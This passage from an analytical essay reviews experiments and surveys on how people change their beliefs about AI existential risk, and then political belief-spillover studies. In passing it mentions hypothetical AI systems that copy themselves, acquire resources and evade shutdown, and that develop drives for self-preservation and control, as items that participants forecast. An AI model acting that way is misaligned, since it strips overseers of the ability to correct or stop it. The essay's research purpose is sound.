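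The buttons also turn small changes of mind into large changes in the numbers. To calculate averages, the pollsters represented each range by something like its geometric mean, which is about 11% for the 5–25% button and about 2% for the 1–5% button. Moving from the first to the second would therefore count as a fall of about nine points, seven times the arguments' average effect of 1.3 points. A few people who hesitated between two buttons could easily hide an effect that small or create a false one.

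The argument from expert opinion ranked last, below even the control, but this may be because people updated correctly. It told participants that the typical member of various expert groups often puts the probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment at, for example, 0.4% to 5%. A LessWrong commenter noted that most people who typed a number or used the slider had started above 5%. Someone who started at the average estimate of 24% and moved a quarter of the way towards 5% would end at about 19%. Trusting the experts would therefore make her less worried, although the text was meant to argue for AI risk.

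The commenter suggested testing the views of named people instead, such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose estimates are higher. That would better test whether people follow experts, but it would still not show which crux had changed, because an expert's overall estimate includes no reasons.

People's ratings of how compelling the arguments were are no more informative. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then lowered an estimate from 26% to 0%. The control argument scored well, but another LessWrong commenter pointed out that it may be compelling as a case that AI will contribute to music. Asking people how likely each premise is would be clearer, and for arguments about the cruxes it would also measure the first stage.

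### Headlines about extinction and worry about present harms

The largest experiments on AI risk tested critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If the critics are right, making people more concerned about extinction should make them less concerned about these harms. If both concerns instead come from a shared disposition, such as distrust of AI, both should rise.

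*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total. Each experiment compared four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about threats to humanity's existence. Another saw five about immediate harms, a third saw headlines about benefits, and the control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

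Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans. On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines about existential threats raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points and its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. Both effects were significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested.

Study 3, with 4,800 Americans in June 2024, gave weaker results. On the same 1-to-5 scale, the rating for existential risks rose by 0.25 points and the rating for immediate harms by 0.12, but the second effect was no longer significant after correction. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increases were 0.31 and 0.14, and neither was significant after correction. The increase for existential risks was about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5 but only about 3% of the distance from 1 to 10, so the first stage seems to depend on the response scale.

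Dividing the second effect by the first gives a spillover ratio of 0.64 in Study 1, and 0.48 and 0.45 on the two scales in Study 3. These ratios are imprecise. The p-value for the 0.12-point spillover implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.22, so even if we knew the first effect exactly, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

The word "capability" also covers several different beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. After Study 1, they realised that people might be combining a harm's likelihood with its severity, so in Study 2, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, they asked about likelihood and impact separately.

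Hoes and Gilardi seem right to conclude that there was no consistent evidence that existential threats distract people from immediate harms. The best evidence of distraction came from Study 2, where participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, just short of significance after correction. Biased decisions may have seemed less serious to people who had just been thinking about the end of humanity. But these participants also rated immediate harms as 0.36 points more likely, which was not significant after correction. Neither effect appeared in Study 3, where the changes were 0.11 for impact and 0.07 for likelihood.

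*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, draws a stronger conclusion from the study, that concern about one danger from AI usually goes with concern about others. The capability ratings in Study 1 support this, but the later studies do not clearly support it. The study also did not measure whether institutions neglect present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that discusses the finding, points out that talk of existential risk could affect funding or regulators' priorities even if it does not affect what individuals worry about.

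Survey correlations fit the idea that the concerns go together. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* reports a survey of about 5,600 American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in early 2025. Respondents who agreed with one statement about AI's risks tended to agree with others. People agreed less with a statement about ethical problems when it contrasted those problems with speculative dangers, which suggests that many people object to having to choose between the two concerns. But correlations like these show only static constraint, not whether changing one belief changes the others.

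### What could explain the spillover

If the increase in worry about present harms is real, one possible explanation is that people infer some risks from others. Someone who comes to believe that AI could threaten humanity may conclude that it must be very powerful, and therefore able to replace many workers. This reasoning applies much less well to biased decisions, because crude systems can make them as easily as powerful ones. We also already have evidence of bias in existing systems, and a belief about the chance of extinction adds little to it.

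A spillover ratio of around a half seems large for inference of this kind, but we can't calculate what it should be because participants gave ratings rather than probabilities. Leakage could also explain the spillover, since a headline about AI escaping human control might lead readers to think that companies are careless, which would give them a reason to expect biased systems as well. Or the headlines may have increased people's general distrust of AI.

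Hoes and Gilardi found in a factor analysis that ratings of existential and immediate risks belonged to different factors. This shows that people do not treat all AI risks as the same thing, but it does not rule out a general distrust that influences both ratings. Distinct factors can still be correlated, as mathematical and verbal ability are.

The published data might help distinguish these explanations. In Study 3, participants rated every statement about immediate harms. If they inferred that AI would be powerful, headlines about extinction should have raised ratings for job losses more than ratings for bias. If they only became more distrustful, each rating should have changed in proportion to its loading on distrust. Participants in Study 1 also answered questions about conspiracies, and about false claims unrelated to AI. The false claims could serve as placebo outcomes.

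The groups that read about immediate harms and about benefits also make it possible to apply the proportionality test from the section on shared dispositions to ratings that none of the headlines address. If all three sets of headlines affect these ratings only through distrust of AI, the headlines about benefits should lower them in the same proportions as the alarming headlines raise them.

The scale's upper limit could also have reduced the measured spillover. People in Study 3 rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones before any effect of the headlines, so many of them had less room to give a higher rating for immediate harms. The control group read nothing, so part of each effect may come from having just read about AI.

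Even a clear answer would apply only indirectly to the cruxes. The belief these experiments tried to change is close to the catastrophe estimate itself, and most arguments about losing control of AI don't use present harms as a reason for that estimate. The experiments did not measure whether people changed their minds about timelines, alignment difficulty or power-seeking.

### Experts and several cruxes at once

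Of these experiments, Field's survey of 111 AI experts comes closest to measuring several cruxes. Field randomly assigned participants to one of four readings. Three were an excerpt from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the alignment problem, an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describing a vivid near-future scenario, and an essay by Bill Joy that focuses on the dangers of other technologies. The baseline was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) or existential risk.

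Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Several of these correspond to the cruxes: that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, that we can always turn off systems that behave badly, that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. A study with these questions could detect spillovers from one crux to another.

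After the readings, participants became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks, but the changes were not statistically significant, and different readings produced similar responses. Field takes this as support for the idea that experts have robust and coherent worldviews, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. If answers before and after reading had a correlation of 0.7, a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 SD. The spillovers in the previous section's examples were less than a quarter of that size.

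Some of the experts also rejected what they read. One complained about naive extrapolation from a graph, and another compared a forecast of improvement by orders of magnitude to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions based on computer hardware. Researchers who want to shorten experts' timelines may need a text that answers these objections, or the text will again fail to change those timelines.

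The readings were not designed to change one crux each. *Situational Awareness*, for example, combines a near-term forecast with a frightening story, so a change in views about the off switch could come from either. The statement about AGI being "too far away to be worth worrying about" also combines a date with a judgement. Someone could think AGI is thirty years away and still worry about it, and a text that changes their priorities could change their answer without changing their timelines. A larger version of this study would do better to ask for a year or a probability, and to use texts that each concern only one crux.

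### Targets and spillovers compared

A search of arXiv for randomised tests of AI risk arguments and of messages about expert consensus found no experiment that changed one crux and then measured the effect on the others. Field measured several cruxes but did not detect a change in any. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which the search also found, surveyed a single audience without random assignment.

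The table gives effects in the original units. For Hoes and Gilardi, it shows the effects on the capability ratings of reading headlines about existential threats, compared with reading no headlines.

| Experiment | Target belief | First stage | Untargeted beliefs measured | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | When AI will automate jobs | Small at most | Worry about job loss; support for policies | No significant effect of earlier dates on either |
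| AI Impacts, main round | A different premise for each argument | Not measured | Catastrophe estimate | +1.3 points, before to after |
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 1 | Existential risks from AI | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale | Immediate harms from AI | +0.18 (ratio 0.64) |
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | Existential risks from AI | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale | Immediate harms from AI | +0.12, not significant after correction (ratio 0.48) |
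| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | Existential risks from AI | +0.31 on a 1–10 scale, not significant after correction | Immediate harms from AI | +0.14, not significant (ratio 0.45) |
| Field | Several beliefs in each reading | No significant change | Nine beliefs, including several cruxes, with no single target | No significant change |

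## Before-and-after studies and structured disagreements

Researchers have also studied how people change their minds about AI risk without assigning arguments at random. Some have asked an audience the same question before and after a talk. Others have asked people who disagree how their estimates would change if particular events happened.

### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI. He summarised his case in about 13 minutes, then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard. Kestin raised objections, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions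 for 13 minutes.

Kestin and Soares asked attendees before and after the event how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges. Of about 180 people, 89 answered both times. Using the midpoint of each range, their average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most (54) did not change their answer, while 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

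People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Higher | Same | Lower | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

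Familiarity was not significantly related to people's estimates before the event, so different starting points do not explain why newcomers changed their estimates more. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the objections, but only two experts changed their answers. A simpler explanation for the overall pattern is that people who already knew the arguments had already taken them into account, as we would expect if people were responding to the content of the talk.

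But people who know a subject well also tend to have firmer opinions about it, so a speaker's manner may affect them less too. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone surprised by the talk may have concluded that she had known very little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

Attendees' average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise (0.80) among those who had known a little beforehand. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident (a correlation of 0.29). Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a listener swayed by the speaker's skill would also leave with a higher estimate and more confidence in it.

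### What the Harvard study leaves out

Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. Although the polling was anonymous, Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk did not convince them, the answers of those who stayed would make its effect look too large. Surveying a random half of the audience only before the event and the other half only after it would have given a fair comparison, but it still would not have separated the effect of the arguments from that of the atmosphere in the room.

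The event did not target a single belief either, since Soares and Kestin discussed the whole case for extinction. The survey did not measure any of the cruxes separately. Its only other question about AI risk was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement was 93% before the event and 96% after it. That opinion is more likely to follow from a high catastrophe estimate than to be a reason for one.

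The wording of the main question narrows down the possible causes. It sets no deadline, so beliefs about timelines should have little effect on the answer. It also assumes that companies proceed unimpeded, which excludes much of society's response. If attendees reasoned their way to higher estimates, they probably changed their minds about alignment difficulty or power-seeking. The survey didn't ask about either belief, though doing so would have added perhaps a minute.

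Soares gave the talk and was an author of both the book and the study, and Kestin moderated the discussion. A replication would be more convincing if it were run by people with no stake in the event and had a more typical audience. This audience's median answer was already in the 40–60% range before Soares began, while AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question in a 2023 survey.

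### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 project gave people much longer to change their minds. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find the evidence that would change each side's view. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts. The concerned group was made up of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI.

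Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's mean also fell, from 28.4% to 23.8%. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so there is little sign that they became more worried.

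Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the groups still disagreed. In a final survey, each group summarised the other's best arguments much as the other group would have. Rosenberg and colleagues think this raises the question of how much beliefs about AI risk depend on explicit arguments, and how much on worldviews that are hard to put into words.

But we would expect the same result if everyone's beliefs came from inference. A skeptic who can describe the argument for power-seeking accurately but rejects its premises has no reason to change her conclusion. The project was not designed to change any one crux, so it has no change in a targeted belief to compare with the small change in catastrophe estimates.

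Personality may also contribute to the disagreement. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute says the skeptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers suspected that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. Either trait could act as a shared disposition. But the extra time the skeptics spent is weak evidence of a personality difference, because the organisers gave them extra reading and sessions with experts.

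### Forecasting a change of mind

Participants' conditional forecasts are more useful for studying inference. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be if the event happened.

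The table shows some of the leading cruxes. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
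| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their catastrophe estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

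Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person's beliefs. But the medians suggest that the two groups would react differently to the same news. A theoretical solution to alignment would reduce the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the skeptics' median unchanged. If beliefs spill over through inference, an essay that convinced both groups that such a solution was likely would produce a large spillover in the concerned group and almost none among the skeptics. Similarly, a change of mind by the alignment researchers, one of whom is Soares, would matter a great deal to the concerned group and not at all to the median skeptic.

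### One forecast worked through

Rosenberg and colleagues give the full figures on the METR question for two participants, a concerned one whom they call Yael and a skeptic they call Blake. Yael's catastrophe estimate was 22.9%. Yael gave METR's finding a 31.5% chance, and put the chance of catastrophe at 30.5% if it happened. Participants did not state what they would believe if an event did not happen, so Rosenberg and colleagues calculated it from the other three numbers:

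(22.9% − 0.315 × 30.5%) ÷ 0.685 ≈ 19.4%

Yael's estimate should therefore rise by 7.6 points if METR reports these abilities by the end of 2030, and fall by 3.5 points if it does not. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall cancel out, since 0.315 × 7.6 and 0.685 × 3.5 are both about 2.4. They have to cancel for anyone with coherent beliefs, because someone who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried.

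The conditional difference is 30.5 − 19.4, or 11.1 points, which gives a spillover ratio of about 0.11. If an essay raised Yael's probability of the finding by 20 points and left the two conditional estimates unchanged, Yael's catastrophe estimate should rise by about 2.2 points under Jeffrey's rule. Blake's catastrophe estimate was 0.20%, and would be 0.22% with the finding and 0.196% without it, so the same 20-point increase should raise it by only about 0.005 points.

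The METR question was the best one for bringing the two groups closer together, but not very close. Yael and Blake now differ by 22.7 points. The gap would grow to 30.3 points if METR reported the abilities and shrink to 19.2 if it did not. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's probabilities that METR will report them into a single figure of about 22%, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point smaller than today's. They report a reduction of 1.2 points because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

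This reduction depends on using 22% instead of Yael's own 31.5%. With Yael's figure, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. The groups are expected to converge mainly because the dangerous abilities will probably not appear by 2030, which would reassure the concerned group.

### Same event, opposite conclusions

Some participants explained their conditional forecasts by reasoning from one crux to another. One concerned participant started from 35% and added ten points if METR made its finding, because that would mean shorter timelines. Others said they would be less worried, because the finding would show that the tests were working. Another thought that shorter timelines and a better policy response might offset each other.

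They disagreed even more about whether AI would produce "transformative" economic growth by 2070, meaning a year in which world GDP grows by more than 15%. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw very fast growth as a sign that powerful AI was dangerous, and others saw it as a sign that people had learned to control it.

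This question was also the most informative for the concerned group, whose members split six to five on the direction of the effect. The effects of an essay about growth on members' other beliefs could therefore largely cancel out in the group's average.

One participant's account of changing their mind also fits the conditional forecasts fairly well. This person lowered their catastrophe estimate from 21% to 18%, mainly after thinking more about regulation, which they had not really considered before and now thought "somewhat likely" in at least the EU and the US. On the project's main question about AI regulation, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 18% with regulation and 27.8% without it. Given that 9.8-point difference, a three-point fall would require regulation to seem about 31 percentage points more likely, which is plausible for someone who had barely considered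 it. But this calculation uses the group's medians rather than the person's own forecasts, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

### Tools and agents

Field's survey of AI experts gives more evidence about which beliefs go together than about how they change. Field found two clusters of beliefs, which he calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster think that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the second expect AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

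People could form either cluster by inference. A system without goals has no reason to resist being turned off, and a system we can always turn off is less likely to cause a catastrophe. A general attitude, such as pessimism or distrust of technology, could also produce the clusters. A general readiness to think of AI as having a mind is a less likely explanation. Field also asked respondents whether they agreed that some AI systems, now or in the future, may have a welfare that we should care about. If this readiness explained the clusters, people in the "agent" cluster should have been much more likely to agree. But 57% of all respondents agreed, and their answers to this question had little correlation with their other beliefs.

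The "timelines" in Field's clusters show when respondents thought people *should* build artificial general intelligence, not when they expected it to arrive. People who consider AI dangerous unsurprisingly want to wait, but this is not evidence about whether an earlier expected date makes them more worried.

Field also found that experts who knew more about AI safety were more concerned. The survey asked about four safety concepts, including instrumental convergence and "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from not knowing the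 research than from disagreeing with it.

This correlation is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in that belief, and a small group may be responsible for much of it. AI safety researchers were about 9% of the sample, and Field recruited most of them through a single fellowship programme. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Those figures imply a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and holding that belief. Safety researchers also know the vocabulary, so they could make familiarity look important even if it made no difference among everyone else. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it.

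The Harvard audience showed no such link before the talk, perhaps because people who knew the arguments and rejected them did not attend. If not knowing the arguments causes skepticism, teaching newcomers the arguments should make them more worried. The Harvard newcomers did become more worried, but they had chosen to attend. Field's readers had not sought out the texts they read, and his small sample showed no significant change.

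### Stated and actual changes of mind

Field measured beliefs before and after the readings, so he did not have to rely on people's own judgement of whether a text had changed their views. He also asked how plausible and convincing they found each text. Stuart Russell's excerpt scored highest, but it did not change beliefs significantly more than the others did. The AI Impacts poll found a similar mismatch with its argument about music. People can find a text convincing because it says what they already believe, in which case reading it does not change their beliefs.

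People also find it hard to say whether they have changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents whether their beliefs had changed. About 34% described a change, 24% described none, and for 41% the answer was complicated. Some of the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Similarly, a debate about AI might leave a person's timelines unchanged but change how much she thinks timelines matter. Asking her whether she had changed her mind would not show which of these two beliefs had changed.

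Conditional forecasts avoid that problem, but they may still predict poorly what people would do after reading an essay. A forecaster has to think about how METR's finding bears on catastrophe, whereas a reader may not.

The forecasts also depend on why the event happens. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered what an event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. For instance, a participant might be more worried if governments passed strict AI laws, because she would assume that something had gone wrong first. If an essay convinced her that such laws were likely because politicians had become more cautious, she would lose that reason for worry, and her original conditional estimate would no longer apply.

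Participants may also have pictured different events. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong summary asked whether evading shutdown would only require an AI system to run copies of itself on several cloud services, or would require it to break into secure computing clusters, which the commenter thought would be much harder. Small differences in procedure may matter too. The concerned group's median probability for METR's finding was 40% when they spent ten minutes on the question, and 25% when they spent about an hour on a slightly different version.

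Researchers could avoid some of these problems by using many different questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues gathered 75 questions for *Conditional Trees* from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. But researchers cannot simply add together the effects of several events, because one event may make another more likely or less informative. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations of events.

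Estimates also change for reasons not on any list. The concerned group's median fell by five points in eight weeks, more than twice as far as the group had forecast it would fall if METR found nothing by the end of 2030. Most of the project's questions will resolve in 2030, and researchers could then compare each participant's new catastrophe estimate with the one their 2023 answers implied. But by then, seven years of other news about AI will also have affected those estimates.

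## Experiments on other subjects

Hardly any randomized experiments have changed one belief about AI risk and measured the effect on others, but researchers have run such experiments on political opinions, beliefs about the economy and conspiracy theories. These experiments show how readily people who change one belief also change others. Their relevance to AI risk depends on how the beliefs in each experiment are connected.

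### Four articles on government waste

Coppock and Green's largest study used four published opinion pieces. One attacked subsidies for Amtrak, the American passenger railway, and another argued for a flat tax. A third described long waits for veterans' health care, and the fourth defended Wall Street bankers and called for less regulation. All four argued that government wastes money or distorts markets. Participants read one piece or were in a control group, then answered four questions on each of the four subjects.

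Two of the three samples came from the online services MTurk and Lucid. The third was an "elite" sample of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and finance workers, 97% of whom read the news at least daily. The correlations in the table are averages over pairs of questions.

| Sample | People | Correlation within a subject | Correlation across subjects | Effect on target (SD) | Effect on other subjects (SD) | Spillover ratio (95% interval) |
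|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | 3,001 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8.1% to 8.7%) |
| Elite | 2,181 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−25.7% to 26.2%) |
| Lucid | 2,524 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24% to 5%) |

The articles changed opinions on their own subjects, with 39 of 48 effects significant. Nine of the 144 effects on other subjects were significant, but chance alone would produce about seven, and none of the nine remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Opinions on the other subjects still had not shifted to match after ten days or a month.

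Across the three samples, the spillover ratio was −1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −8% to 6%. The published article gave the ratio as 1.4%, but *Errata On Coppock and Green (2022)* corrects this and seven smaller errors, none of which changes a conclusion.

The elite sample most resembles the experts and forum readers who argue about AI risk. Elites' opinions on different subjects were much more strongly correlated than other people's, but reading an article about one subject had little or no effect on their opinions about the others. This estimate is imprecise, partly because the articles changed elites' opinions on the subject they read about only about half as much as they changed MTurk participants' opinions.

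A rough calculation suggests that it is still informative. Answers to single questions contain error, which makes people's views on different subjects look less closely related than they are. If the four questions on each subject measure one underlying view, we can correct for this by dividing the correlation between answers on different subjects by the correlation between answers on the same subject. This gives 0.56 for the elites and 0.20 for MTurk. If views were correlated only because people inferred their views on each subject from their views on the others, equally in both directions, the spillover ratios should be about 30% and 10%. Both figures are slightly above the upper limits of the intervals in the table, so the correlations probably have some other source as well. But the articles may have changed answers to particular questions more than they changed the underlying views, which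 would weaken this test.

The result is stronger evidence against a change in disposition than against inference. That Amtrak loses money is almost no evidence about whether a flat tax would work, so someone who reasoned perfectly might have a conditional difference close to zero. But if the articles had made readers more distrustful of government in general, their opinions on all four subjects should have moved. Leakage should also have moved them, because every article contained remarks about government that readers could have applied to the other articles' subjects.

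Coppock and Green also review an experiment by Kyle Peyton (2020) that targeted such a disposition directly. Peyton changed people's trust in government, but their support for redistribution did not change. In another study they review, Daniel Hopkins and Jonathan Mummolo (2017) showed people short arguments by US senators against wasteful spending. For the most part, each argument changed people's views only on the kind of spending it was about.

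### Religious employers and a graph of inequality

Coppock and Green's second study asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half of participants, the question specified employers "who have deeply held religious convictions". This raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale among 1,087 people, and by 0.41 points in a replication with 2,954. Participants then answered four related questions, on whether officials with religious objections could refuse to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples, on a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage, and on prayer in schools. Of the eight effects on these questions across the two experiments, only one was significant, and it was opposite to the expected direction. In the replication, people who had read about religious employers were 3.8 percentage points less likely to say that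 the officials could refuse.

This test is weaker than it seems because the study may not have changed anyone's mind. Someone could have believed all along that religious employers deserve an exemption and other employers do not. She would agree more with the version of the question that mentions religion, but she would have no new belief to draw inferences from. The study shows that a consideration people have just thought about does not automatically affect their next answers, but it doesn't show what happens when a belief changes.

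The third study does change a belief. It reanalyses and repeats an experiment by Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White (2018), who showed people a graph of income inequality in the United States. The rise in inequality looked small in one version, which had a vertical axis from 0 to 100, and large in the other, which was zoomed in. The share of people who believed inequality had risen was 26 percentage points higher with the zoomed-in graph in the original experiment and 23 points higher in the replication. Participants also rated statements about whether the economic system is fair. Their belief that it is fair fell by 0.18 SD in the original and 0.07 SD in the replication, but neither change was significant.

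Coppock and Green conclude that few people adjust one belief to fit the other, but their estimates are compatible with more adjustment than that. The average of the two estimates, weighted by precision, is a fall in belief in fairness of 0.10 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.01. The graph changed the belief about inequality by about 0.5 SD, so the spillover ratio is about one fifth in size, the figure used in the earlier sample-size calculations. If the fall came only from the quarter of participants whose belief about inequality had changed, their belief in fairness fell by about 0.4 SD on average. That would be a substantial effect, although the confidence interval also includes no effect.

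Participants may also have reacted in opposite ways. Trump and White tested the prediction that greater inequality makes people more motivated to defend the system, which is the opposite of what Coppock and Green predicted. If some people react this way while others conclude that the system is unfair, the two reactions partly cancel out in the average.

Leakage is less of a problem here than in most of these experiments, because both graphs showed the same data and neither commented on fairness. If the spillover is real, inference is a plausible explanation. But a steep line may also have annoyed people, and Coppock and Green report no placebo outcome that would let us check.

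### Telling people about the connection

Even if people don't notice connections on their own, they may use them when someone points them out. Coppock and Green tested this on people who preferred smaller government with fewer services but wanted more spending on education. For a random half, the researchers said they had noticed both answers and would like to check the one about education. Everyone then gave their views on five other kinds of federal spending, such as defence and foreign aid.

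People favoured less spending after Coppock and Green pointed out the inconsistency in their views. On a scale from −1 (cut all five) to 1 (increase all five), these people averaged 0.14, compared with 0.32 for the others. The replication found a similar difference, 0.08 compared with 0.23. Too few people had the opposite inconsistency (preferring larger government but less spending on education) to show whether the reminder affected them.

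Coppock and Green use this result to support their suggestion that criticism keeps elites' opinions consistent, even if elites rarely adjust one opinion to fit another on their own. The experiment shows that criticism can have this effect, at least for a few minutes, but not whether the participants reasoned from their general principle or only wanted to avoid another awkward question.

In *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* (2025), Turgut Keskintürk tested a gentler reminder. He randomly assigned 2,414 Americans to five groups. One group saw Trump and White's graph, and another saw an animation about social mobility, which is people's chance of moving up or down the economic ladder. Two more groups each saw one of these followed by a sentence suggesting that experts see a link between inequality and mobility. The fifth was a control group. He preregistered the prediction that the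 graph and the animation would each change beliefs about the other's subject only in the groups that read this sentence.

The graph and the animation had large effects on the beliefs they targeted. Neither had a significant effect on beliefs about the other subject, with or without the reminder. With the reminder, the estimates were in the expected direction but very imprecise. Most participants said their answers on inequality and mobility were consistent with each other, and many of those who were less sure wrote that the issues were complicated.

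If the five groups were equal, each had about 480 people. If a treatment moved the targeted belief by 0.5 SD and a related belief by a fifth as much, comparing two groups of that size would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant spillover. The reminder was also vague. One version said that inequality "may be linked to differences in social mobility", without saying whether more inequality meant less mobility. Coppock and Green's message quoted people's own contradictory answers back to them, which is much harder to ignore.

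Keskintürk did not try to publish the experiment in a journal, and he writes that most researchers he knows who look for this kind of effect do not publish their trials either. If he is right, spillovers are probably rarer than the published studies suggest.

### Closer beliefs change more

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt found that changing one political attitude also changed others, with typically larger effects on attitudes closer to the target on their map of political opinions. Their two experiments had 3,004 and 2,999 participants and followed three pilot studies with 2,788 more. They randomly assigned the participants in each experiment to a control group or one of two treatments. In both experiments, one treatment changed attitudes on banking. The other changed attitudes on terrorism in the first experiment and on crime in the second.

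This does not necessarily conflict with Coppock and Green's results. Among their MTurk participants, questions on different subjects had an average correlation of only 0.06, so a map like Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's would place most of those subjects far apart. The opinions that did change were the four on the article's own subject, which correlated much more strongly. Whether we call this spillover depends on what we count as separate beliefs. For example, an essay arguing that advanced AI will exist by 2035 will surely also raise readers' estimates of the chance that it exists by 2040, but we wouldn't count that as spillover between separate beliefs.

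Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt also found that changes in the other attitudes were generally related to, and mediated by, changes in the targeted one. "Mediated" means that a statistical model attributes the treatment's effect on the other attitudes to the change in the targeted one. We would expect this if people inferred one attitude from another. But the researchers randomised only the treatment, so they couldn't control whose targeted attitude changed. Someone who became generally more fearful after reading about terrorism would change several attitudes at once, and the model would show mediation here too. Leakage could produce the same pattern if a text about one attitude gave people reasons that also applied to related attitudes. The results are therefore good evidence that spillovers follow existing connections, but weaker evidence about why they do.

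The clearest exception to the null results in Coppock and Green's review is a field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016). Canvassers went door to door talking with voters about transgender rights. The conversations changed opinions on that subject and also on gay rights.

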